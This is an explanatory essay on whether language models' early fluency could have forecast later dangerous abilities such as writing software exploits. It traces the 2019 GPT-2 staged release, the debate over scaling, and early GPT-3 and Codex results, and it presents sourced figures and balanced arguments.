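# Forecasting dangerous capabilities of language models from their earlier fluency

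## What fluency is and what is being forecast

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote convincing text. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) gave fear of misuse as the reason. In April 2026 a rival company, Anthropic, gave only selected partners access to its language model Claude Mythos Preview because the model wrote working attacks on software, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes. This raises the question of whether people could have forecast the ability to attack software from the earlier fluency.

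The answer depends a good deal on what one means by writing well, by being able to attack software, and by a warning.

### How a language model learns

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the idea with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words, where "all" has a probability of 44 percent, "the" 33, "your" 15 and "that" 8. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

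In pre-training, the first stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and, at every position, compare the probabilities it gave with the token the author wrote. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right tokens. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right token more probable. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages with this objective alone.

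Training a model only to predict words can teach it a good deal. A model gets better at finishing "The square root of 4 is" if it has learned some arithmetic, and better at naming who wrote *A Room of One's Own* if it has learned some literary history. Both examples come from Jurafsky and Martin, who add that a model can pick up prejudices the same way, such as calling every professor "he". This is why people thought that learning to predict words might give a model other abilities too.

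Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. Some of it still consists of predicting text, but the text is selected, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can often score code and mathematics by running the code or checking the result. The target is then a correct solution, whether or not anyone has written one like it.

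The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, found that model improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used. Earlier improvements had come largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in pre-training. How well a model predicts text therefore probably reflects a shrinking part of what makes it capable.

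### Loss and perplexity

Loss is the average penalty a model receives for the probability it gave to the actual next token. For a single token the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability:

penalty = −log₂ p(actual next token)

With logarithms to base 2, the negative log probability is measured in bits. It is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, and one bit more for each further halving. In the textbook's example, the model's negative log probability is about 1.2 bits if the next word is "all" and about 3.6 bits if it is "that".

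Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually came next. The penalties are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the loss is their average, 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, here 2² = 4, which means the model did as well as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. As *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* explains, a model that gives every actual word a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1, and a model that gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability has a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary.

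One badly predicted word can raise perplexity a lot. If the last probability in the example were 1/1,024 instead of 1/8, the penalty for that word would be 10 bits, the average would rise to about 4.3 bits, and the perplexity would rise from 4 to about 20, even though the other two predictions were unchanged.

Many papers calculate loss with natural logarithms, so a loss of 2 bits is reported as 1.39, but the perplexity is still 4. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing it only between models that split text the same way.

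### Fluency, loss and success at tasks

Fluency here means producing grammatical, coherent and natural-sounding text, whether or not it is true or useful. Readers judge fluency from the text a model writes, while loss is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to existing text. Larger versions of GPT-2 did produce coherent text more easily than smaller ones, but fluency and loss can diverge widely.

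People write fluently but are worse than language models at predicting the next token. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages from the web. They were right 29 percent of the time, while GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, was right 56 percent of the time. A model less than a tenth the size of GPT-2 beat every participant, though nobody would expect it to write better essays than they do. Practice barely helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, scored about the same as everyone else. Part of the gap between people and models may come from the odd places where models split words, since it narrowed considerably when the researchers kept only whole-word tokens.

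The same model can also write well or terribly, depending on how each word is chosen from its predictions. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compared several methods. Always choosing the most probable next word produced text with a perplexity of 1.50 under the model and a repetition rate of about 74 percent. Human-written text had a perplexity of 12.38 and a repetition rate of 0.28 percent, which suggests that good prose contains many words other than the most probable choice.

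Downstream ability is success at a task other than predicting text, such as fixing a program. It is still connected to prediction. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can answer who wrote *The Origin of Species* simply by giving a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". But pre-training rewards predictable, coherent text and has no way of enforcing truth. GPT-2 could write a page of coherent prose, but it sometimes described fires burning under water.

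OpenAI reported that GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 18 on one collection of Wikipedia text, against a previous record of 39. But the model remained far behind the best systems of the day on question answering, summarization and translation. Jurafsky and Martin write in the 2025 draft of their textbook that the only way to know whether a better language model helps with a task is to try it on the task. Loss can still be useful to a forecaster if it moves in step with task results, but only data can settle whether it does.

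### Finding a flaw and using it

A dangerous capability is one that could cause serious harm if people misuse it or leave it unchecked. The one that worried Anthropic in 2026 has two parts, and an attacker needs both: vulnerability discovery, which is finding a weakness in software, and exploit development, which is turning a known weakness into a working attack. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns against confusing the two.

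A hypothetical museum cloakroom has a kiosk where visitors type their names to get a printed tag and a locker. The programmer left room for twenty letters and forgot to make the kiosk refuse longer names. Someone who reads the code and notices the missing check has discovered a vulnerability. If she then types forty letters and the screen freezes, she has a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real and that a visitor can reach it. She still cannot open anybody's locker. To do that, she would have to work out what to type so that the kiosk released a door of her choosing instead of freezing, and she might also have to get past a second lock that the museum had fitted as a precaution. Only this last step produces an exploit, and it may be impossible.

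The same is true of real software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) notes that a proof of concept shows only that a bug is reproducible or reachable, not whether an attacker could do harm with it. For example, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, after years of automated testing and human review had missed it. But Carlini and colleagues judged that the flaw would be difficult to turn into a working exploit.

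*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured the gap between the two abilities using 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model received the repair and a description of the flaw. The test records which of 16 capabilities the model demonstrates, from running the faulty line of code, through causing a crash, to running code of the attacker's choice. Eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes, but only one ever ran code of the attacker's choice, and it needed its developer's own software tools to do so.

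Several earlier tests had counted a crash as success, so anyone who relied on them could have announced that models could develop exploits well before this was true.

### Four questions in one forecast

Forecasts about AI tend to combine several claims. An invented example is "Language models will keep improving, and within three years they will write exploits that shut down hospitals." It includes claims about whether ability will grow, which ability will appear and when, and how much harm will follow. Any of these can be right while the others are wrong.

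A fall in loss bears most directly on whether ability will grow. That growth is less certain than it may seem, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible between now and 2030.

Predicting a specific ability is much harder than predicting general progress. A loss of 2 bits does not indicate whether a model can translate text or write exploits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes capabilities as "jagged" and notes that new ones sometimes emerge unpredictably. In 2025, leading systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while systems of the same generation still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Someone who correctly predicted great progress in that period could easily have been wrong about which abilities would improve.

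A forecaster can also predict the right ability but miss the date by ten years. Such a forecast is close to useless for someone deciding when to hire security staff, though a historian of ideas may still count it as a success.

Harm also depends on who has access to the model, how quickly defenders repair their software, and what attackers want and can afford. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more from such models in the long run but acknowledge that attackers could have the advantage at first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

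Warnings about harm are also hard to test, because people act on them. Suppose a company restricts a model because it writes exploits, and its partners use the time to repair their systems. If little damage follows, that does not show that the model could not write exploits. The restriction may not have prevented any damage either, since there might have been little without it.

### What a reliable early sign would have to do

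A reliable early sign must appear before the ability, be absent where the ability will not follow, and leave time to act.

The easiest of these conditions to meet is that fluency appears before the dangerous capability, and that alone proves little. GPT-2's prose preceded Mythos Preview's exploits by seven years, but so did every other feature of GPT-2, including its tendency to repeat text.

The requirement of absence is where a tempting sign can fail. Suppose there are 20 families of language models and that 2 of them go on to produce a model that writes exploits within five years. If all 20 families are fluent, then a fluent family has a 10 percent chance of being one of the dangerous ones, which is exactly the chance one would have given it without reading a word of its output. Now suppose that some other sign, say a modest score on a hard programming test, appears in only 4 families,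 including the 2 that matter. A family with that sign has a 50 percent chance. Fluency misses no dangerous family in this example, and in hindsight it would look like an excellent alarm. It is a poor one because it goes off for everybody. (The five-year limit matters too. Without one, a family that has not yet produced exploits can always count as a case still to come.)

Fluency could help predict exploit development without causing it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm. Both might result from larger training runs, and fluency could be informative as long as that connection held. Post-training may weaken the connection. If developers improve a model's code by rewarding programs that work, its ability to attack software could rise sharply while its prose changes little.

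How much warning time is enough depends on what people need to do with it, and repairing software is slow. When Carlini and colleagues published their findings after about a month of testing, more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched. Their rules allowed up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and disclosing its details. A sign that appeared three weeks before the ability would have helped the people making the repairs very little.

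A warning that comes years ahead but doesn't identify a particular ability gives people plenty of time to act but very little idea of what to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too soon may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed.

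## The GPT-2 warning of 2019 and its outcome

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and released only the smallest of the model's four versions, withholding the training data and training code. The announcement was considerably more hedged than the claim many people remember, that the model was dangerous.

### What OpenAI feared

OpenAI could imagine people using systems like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages, and abusive or faked social media posts. It also expected good uses, including writing assistants and better dialogue agents.

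All four misuses consist of writing something that a reader will believe, whether or not it is true, so fluency is most of the dangerous capability. OpenAI only had to predict that convincing text would become cheaper and better, which is much easier than predicting that a model that writes well will one day attack software.

The announcement's list of malicious uses did not include writing exploits. It mentioned cybersecurity only as a field whose researchers, like those in biotechnology, had long debated what was safe to publish. OpenAI did allow for "other applications we can't yet anticipate", but that phrase is too broad to count as a prediction of exploits.

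OpenAI wrote that it was not sure it had made the right decision. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. It promised to revisit the decision in six months.

### The evidence in February 2019

GPT-2 usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample. About half its samples were reasonable on subjects that came up often in its training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but it could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. It sometimes described fires under water or changed the subject abruptly. OpenAI picked the published samples by hand but thought they were fairly typical.

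GPT-2 did poorly on other tasks, even where it set records. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 71 percent. The previous record was 64 percent, and people score above 92 percent. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a long passage, it scored 63 percent, while people score above 95 percent.

These failures weaken the warning less than they might seem to. A company could not let a model answer its customers if half the answers were nonsense, but a propagandist who wants ten articles can generate twenty and throw half away. The warning's main weakness was the limited evidence about misuse. OpenAI described training GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews so that it would write a review to match a chosen star rating, which is at least close to writing a fake post, but it reported no experiments on impersonation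 or phishing.

### Headlines and critics

The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in the February announcement or in the posts that accompanied the later releases in August and November. It seems to have come from the press. The day after the announcement, The Independent ran the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), and Robitzski (2019) used nearly the same words in the title of an article for Futurism. According to The Next Web, OpenAI later explained that it had not known whether the model was dangerous, and that it was more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2. *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, published by The Decoder in 2026, still quotes the phrase as OpenAI's own.

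How to judge the forecast depends on its wording. A year without harm would count heavily against someone who had called the model dangerous, but much less against someone who had said they were unsure.

OpenAI was partly to blame for the confusion. It briefed selected journalists in advance, in an email that combined news about GPT-2 with concerns about language models in general. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model but that no researcher Gardner knew of had. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, jokingly asked whether people should stop having babies, since every new human could also spread fake news.

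Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, took the warning more seriously. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that most academics in the field were negative because they saw a larger version of an existing model and suspected a bid for publicity. Howard thought they were missing the point, because showing that something can be done is often the hardest step in technology. But Howard could not decide whether OpenAI should release the model. Howard estimated that anyone could train a copy in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford this, but it was too expensive for the small groups that might build defenses.

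Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, though he accepted that the most worrying users could build their own copies of GPT-2. His main fear was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Somebody had flooded the US communications regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, which could be identified as fake because nearly all of them followed the same few formats. A model like GPT-2 could write each comment differently at almost no cost.

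### The staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI turned its one-off decision into a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. It also gave outside partners access to the versions it still withheld. The parameters in the table are the model's weights, and more of them generally means a more capable model. OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later restated them. The last column shows how credible readers found the news articles generated by each version, in a survey by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University.

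| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

In an earlier, simpler test, Kreps and McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article, let it write the rest, and had a person pick the most readable results. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group of readers judged these articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the newspaper. The scores in the table come from a follow-up without hand-picking, which is closer to how a spammer would work.

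*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full account of the episode, explains why model size made so little difference to readers. Larger models were more accurate, but readers cared less about accuracy than about whether the story was believable. Many noticed errors and explained them away.

The last doubling in size added only 0.19 points, after 0.65 for the doubling before it, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the largest model. The slowdown is also an early hint that forecasting from fluency may be unreliable. Three models are a small sample, but someone who tracked progress by how convincing readers found the text would have seen it leveling off in 2019, before language models gained most of their current abilities.

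### Could anyone detect it?

A simple detector distinguished GPT-2's text from human text with 88 percent accuracy for the smallest model and 74 percent for the largest, compared with 50 percent for guessing. OpenAI then built a better detector from another language model, which was about 95 percent accurate on text from the largest GPT-2 model.

Even 95 percent accuracy is too low for a detector working alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of post catches 9,500 of the machine-written ones but also flags 49,500 posts by real people, so only about one flagged post in six is machine-written. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990, so about ten in eleven flagged posts would be machine-written. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9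 to 99.99 percent.

A determined opponent could also make detection harder by training the model further. When the researchers did this to GPT-2 with Amazon reviews and used the original model to detect the retrained model's output, accuracy fell to 76 percent. Solaiman and colleagues therefore expected websites to rely more on other clues, such as how quickly an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address.

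### Did anyone misuse it?

OpenAI watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but little sign that they understood the technology, and the talk had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage, so OpenAI's warning may have prompted some of the interest in misuse that it then observed. By November some people were still discussing spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found nobody writing code for either. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was "not as immediate as we previously thought".

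OpenAI acknowledged that it might have missed some misuse, since several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, and a capable intelligence service would not discuss its plans on a public forum. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies also demonstrated the potential for misuse. They trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist texts, and it produced consistent propaganda.

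The lack of misuse before November shows little about the largest model, because most people could not yet use it. It shows more about the 774-million-parameter version, whose text readers found almost as credible and which anyone could download from August, though by November that version had been available for less than three months.

### Replication

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a version and decided not to publish it. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, published theirs that month, partly to show how easy replication was. By then the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was holding back.

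MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected reactions at the time. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released a similar model, Grover, in stages, applauded OpenAI's intention but doubted that it had needed so much fanfare.

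A model can be both easy to copy and harmful, so replication does not refute the warning. But it does limit what withholding a model can achieve, and OpenAI later took this into account in its rules. Fortune (2025) reported that under a 2025 revision of OpenAI's safety framework, the company would consider releasing even a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

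### Clark's verdict after five years

Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, revisited the announcement in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2024). He concluded that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly with much better models released far later. The misuses OpenAI had seen as imminent and significant turned out to be further away and, at least by 2024, less significant.

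Clark attributed part of the error to the team having asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, when few organizations have that much skill. Misuse became common only once products such as ChatGPT made the models easy for anyone to use. The team also failed to foresee what Clark thought was probably the most disruptive use so far, people churning out low-grade content to make money online rather than to deceive voters or steal passwords.

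Clark suspected that holding the model back had also backfired, because other researchers built copies to prove OpenAI wrong. It could not have worked for long, because training GPT-2 soon became much cheaper. Clark estimated the cost at about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 in 2024. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the 2024 cost at about $20.

This is one participant's judgment, and Clark gave no figures for how often any of the misuses occur. His admission about timing and severity is easier to believe than his claim that everything on the list came true, because people rarely play down their own past warnings to flatter themselves.

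### Disinformation and phishing by 2026

Later evidence supports the claim that the misuses are real, but their scale remains uncertain. In 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* counted personalized propaganda, phishing and scams among the misuses of current AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the use of AI for scams and fraud as well documented but finds little systematic data on how common or serious it is. In experiments, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text. Outside the laboratory, the report found documented but not yet widespread use of AI for manipulation.

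The experiments and the field evidence are compatible. Besides written messages, a disinformation campaign needs accounts that look real and an audience that sees the posts, so a model that makes the writing free may change the total cost only a little. Measuring the harm would also require knowing how many victims of an AI-written phishing message would have fallen for one written by a person, which can't be learned by counting AI-written messages.

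### Scoring the warning

OpenAI correctly expected results on language tasks to improve with more data and computing power. It had evidence for this, since the four sizes of GPT-2 already showed performance rising with scale. Clark recalled that the team looked at the model and saw all the larger successors it could build.

The warning was also mostly right about which abilities would follow, within the narrow area of persuasive and deceptive writing. The good uses it named arrived too. But it did not mention attacks on software, and a clue to them appeared within months. By July 2019 a company had trained GPT-2 on about two million software files to build Deep TabNine, which completes programmers' code. Solaiman and colleagues listed it among the model's benefits. Completing a line of code is much easier than writing an exploit, and nobody could fairly have been expected to predict one from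 the other in 2019. Still, Deep TabNine was early evidence that such models could work with software, which convincing news articles would not have revealed.

OpenAI judged the timing poorly. It gave no date, so the written warning cannot be proved wrong about timing, but the company acted as though the misuse might come within months. By November it had concluded that the threat was less immediate, and Clark later gave a similar account.

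OpenAI seems to have overestimated the harm GPT-2 would do, though nobody can calculate by how much. The delay may have prevented some damage, but probably not much, because others quickly copied the model and little happened once the full version was public. There is still too little evidence to say whether the warning was right that fluent models in general would cause serious harm.

### The defense that it was practice

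Some people defend the decision for reasons that have little to do with whether GPT-2 was dangerous. Clark told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that whoever eventually built a far more powerful AI would need historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. Zelikman called GPT-2 a good toy example to debate before harder cases came. On this view, a false alarm over a weak model is little reason to criticize the decision.

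OpenAI and one of its former staff later disagreed about why it had released GPT-2 so cautiously. In its 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that it had treated the model with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power because it then expected a sudden leap to human-level AI. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, as replying that "none of it" rested on expecting such a leap. Brundage said OpenAI had already done what it now recommends, releasing the model in steps and sharing what it learned at each one.

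The 2019 announcement fits Brundage's account better on the main point. In it, OpenAI described no sudden leap and expected its concerns to grow as models improved. But the plan for a staged release came later than Brundage's summary suggests. In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and in May it announced that it would release progressively larger versions.

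Brundage's larger worry was that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to delay a model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that when a technology improves exponentially, people who wait to see harm before acting will act too late. This is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't show that any particular early warning is correct.

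Defending the staged release as practice does not make the forecast correct, and the defense holds only if someone learned something they later used. The evidence for that is mixed. The Allen Institute for AI and the software company Hugging Face held back models of their own in 2019, and OpenAI published a standard agreement for sharing unreleased models with researchers. But according to The Decoder, staged release did not catch on, and companies instead added safeguards and then released their models, until Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in 2026. As with a fire drill, people who remember the exercise as a false alarm may also be slower to act the next time.

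## The view that fluency is a sign of general ability

OpenAI's public warning about GPT-2 concerned deceptive, biased or abusive writing, but some people drew the much broader conclusion that a program that had learned to write well just by predicting text could go on to learn almost anything people write about. If they were right, GPT-2's prose was an early sign of many later abilities, perhaps including attacking software.

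Their argument, extended to attacks, has four steps:

1. Text records the results of people's reasoning.
2. To predict text better and better, a model eventually has to model the reasoning behind it.
3. Program code is text.
4. A model that keeps getting better at predicting text will therefore learn to write programs, and then to attack them.

Fluency matters to this argument because models acquire it early. Every sentence has grammar but very few contain a proof, so a model learns grammar first. On this view, fluent text is a sign that the training method works and that the model will learn harder skills if developers continue.

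### Tasks as a part of language modeling

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it hypothesized that tasks such as translation and summarization "are a subset of general language modeling", and so expected performance on them to improve with scale. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) set out the reasoning in the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*.

A system built for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. The output of a system built for many tasks also depends on the task, so the system estimates p(output | input, task). People describe tasks in words, so a single passage can contain an instruction to translate into French, an English sentence, and the French version. A language model that predicts the French from the instruction and the English is estimating p(output | input, task) for translation.

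The model's loss is the average penalty over the whole passage, while its loss on the translation task comes only from the French words. A perfect predictor gives the right probability at every position, including those of the French words. So a model that reaches the lowest possible loss on the whole text also reaches the lowest possible loss on the task.

This holds only for a perfect predictor. A real model can lower its loss by predicting commas better without improving at French. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that the open problem was whether training could get close to the minimum loss in practice. In their early experiments, large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with supervised training.

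### Alexander's untaught faculties

Scott Alexander took up the idea within days on his blog, Slate Star Codex. His post *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019) describes prediction as a fairly general algorithm that the brain uses, for example, to complete "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to". Alexander added that it would be an exaggeration to say that prediction is all the brain does.

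Alexander (2019), in *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence*, answered critics who called the model a mere pattern matcher by saying that people are pattern matchers too. GPT-2 had picked up skills that need some precision, such as counting to five, matching words to acronyms and writing poetry. "These faculties are untaught," he wrote, and he expected that AI systems could acquire reason in the same way.

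Alexander's boldest example was a proof of P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. He imagined a model with almost unlimited data and computing power that had become extremely good at predicting the next step of any proof. He argued that the simplest such model would probably have the same structure as mathematics itself. Someone could then type "P != NP" and let the model predict the proof one step at a time.

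The example makes it hard to claim that predicting text could never amount to reasoning. But it depends almost entirely on unlimited data and computing power, so it is little help in forecasting what a model that somebody can afford to train will do.

### Why the last reductions in loss are the hardest

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, tried to explain why real models would learn to reason. His essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), prompted by GPT-3, describes what a model learns as its loss falls. He gave the loss in bits per character instead of per token and meant the numbers only as illustrations.

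| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| 5 | How common each letter is, and where spaces go |
| 3–4 | Spelling, punctuation and plurals |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| About 2 | How to write sentences that make sense |
| 1–2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | How to predict text as well as a person |

By the time a model's text sounds human, most of the loss is gone, and the remaining mistakes barely affect the average. Branwen calculated that a model that picks "he" or "she" at random loses less than 0.02 bits per character compared with one that always gets the pronoun right. Describing a character as dead ten sentences after calling her alive adds even less to the loss. Yet Branwen wrote that "the last bits are deepest", because avoiding such mistakes requires keeping track of the world the text describes.

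Suppose a web page shows a short program followed by the number it prints. The program squares the odd numbers in the list 3, 5, 8 and adds the squares. A model that has learned only grammar and the usual layout of such pages can predict that a number comes next. If it spreads its probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 99, its penalty is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Better English would not reduce this penalty, but a model that can compute 9 + 25 = 34 has a penalty near zero. The last line of a proof is similar, since many lines would be grammatical but few follow from the lines above.

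Attacks on software fit the same pattern. If a published page contained the code of the cloakroom kiosk described earlier, a forty-letter name and a record of what happened next, a model would have to detect the missing length check to predict that the screen froze. If the page ended with the exact text that opened locker 12, the model would have to work out the exploit to predict that text.

But solving such a puzzle lowers the loss very little. If the page with the program is 50 tokens long, knowing the answer lowers the average loss on that page by about 0.13 bits. If one page in a thousand contains a puzzle of this kind, the average over all pages falls by 0.00013 bits. A model might gain as much by learning the names of a few more football clubs, and nobody could tell from the loss alone which it had learned.

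Branwen answered that memorizing eventually stops being the best strategy. A large model could store all 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, but there are ten billion ways to add two numbers below 100,000. A model trained on enough sums of different lengths will therefore do better with a general method of adding than with a table of answers. Branwen expected the same of logic and of keeping track of facts.

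He called the general claim the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have a suitable type of network, they only need to train larger and larger ones, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. For decades nobody could test this properly. The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* points out that in 1996 Jeffrey Elman, a pioneer of neural networks, described networks learning language, but GPT-2 was trained on 8 million times as much text.

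Branwen had long doubted the argument. He wrote that it was "logically impeccable" but felt like a magic trick. He thought that learning to reason might take more text than exists, or that a model might go on absorbing facts forever without learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that those who believed the argument had been right.

### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned without teaching

GPT-2's translation was the most striking early evidence, because Radford and colleagues had tried to remove non-English pages from its training data. They later found only about 10 megabytes of French in the data, roughly 500 times less than was usual in similar research. Some of it came with translations, as when an English speaker quoted a French phrase and explained it. GPT-2 scored 11.5 when translating French into English on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. The best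 system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. GPT-2 scored only 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. Radford and colleagues credited the better result to GPT-2's strong command of English, so fluency did help with this task.

GPT-2's summaries were less impressive. The researchers prompted each one by ending a news article with "TL;DR:", which internet users put before a summary. Without it, the score fell from 21.4 to 15.0, so GPT-2 did respond to the request. But three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. GPT-2's output read like a summary but confused details such as how many cars had crashed.

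GPT-2 also answered 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, while the smallest version did not get above 1 percent. For comparison, Alec Radford answered 17 out of 100 correctly. In 2019, then, the evidence for general ability consisted of weak skills that improved as models grew.

GPT-3 made the case much stronger. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put examples of a task in the prompt and asked the model to continue, without changing its weights. In one test they inserted random punctuation or spaces between the letters of a word and asked for the original word. GPT-3 succeeded 8 percent of the time with no examples and 67 percent with 100. It also got 65 percent of a set of college entrance exam analogies right, compared with 57 percent for the average applicant.

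With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly. It could hardly have memorized the longer sums, since Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. It also couldn't have been adding each column separately, because without carrying it would have gotten at most 55 percent of two-digit sums right. But its accuracy fell to about 25 percent with four digits and below 10 percent with five, which would be odd if it had learned the general method. Part of the problem was how the model split numbers into tokens. Branwen reported that adding commas to the numbers markedly improved its five-digit sums.

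Brown and colleagues also tested fluency by asking people to tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones. Fluency and arithmetic developed differently between the second-largest version and the full model.

| | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' accuracy at spotting its articles (guessing gives 50%) | 55% | 52% |
| Two-digit addition | About 50% | 100% |
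| Three-digit addition | Under 10% | 80% |
| Two-digit multiplication | Under 10% | 29% |

Readers could barely tell either model's prose from human writing, so their judgments could hardly show an improvement. Yet correct answers to three-digit addition went from rare to usual from one model to the other. Fluency may show that a model has learned the skills that come early, but it stops being informative after that, which is when the abilities that matter for attacks on software begin to appear.

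### Chess and code

Alexander had argued that GPT-2 could attempt anything that people can write down as text. He asked Branwen whether that included chess, and within a week Branwen's collaborator Shawn Presser had a working version, which he made by training GPT-2 further on written records of games. Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*, from January 2020, describes the result. GPT-2 played about evenly with Alexander, who plays once every couple of years, for much of a game. It then lost its queen because his clumsy opening resembled a standard one and it made the standard reply. Alexander wrote that he still didn't know how impressed to be.

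Programming soon proved far more useful. Branwen found that GPT-3 could write mostly working JavaScript tutorials, although OpenAI had trained it on general text. When OpenAI opened limited access to the model in July 2020, users quickly got it to build simple web pages and operate a web browser.

OpenAI then trained a GPT model further on public code from GitHub to make Codex. In 2021 it reported that a version with 12 billion parameters solved 28.8 percent of a set of short Python problems on the first try, while GPT-3 solved none.

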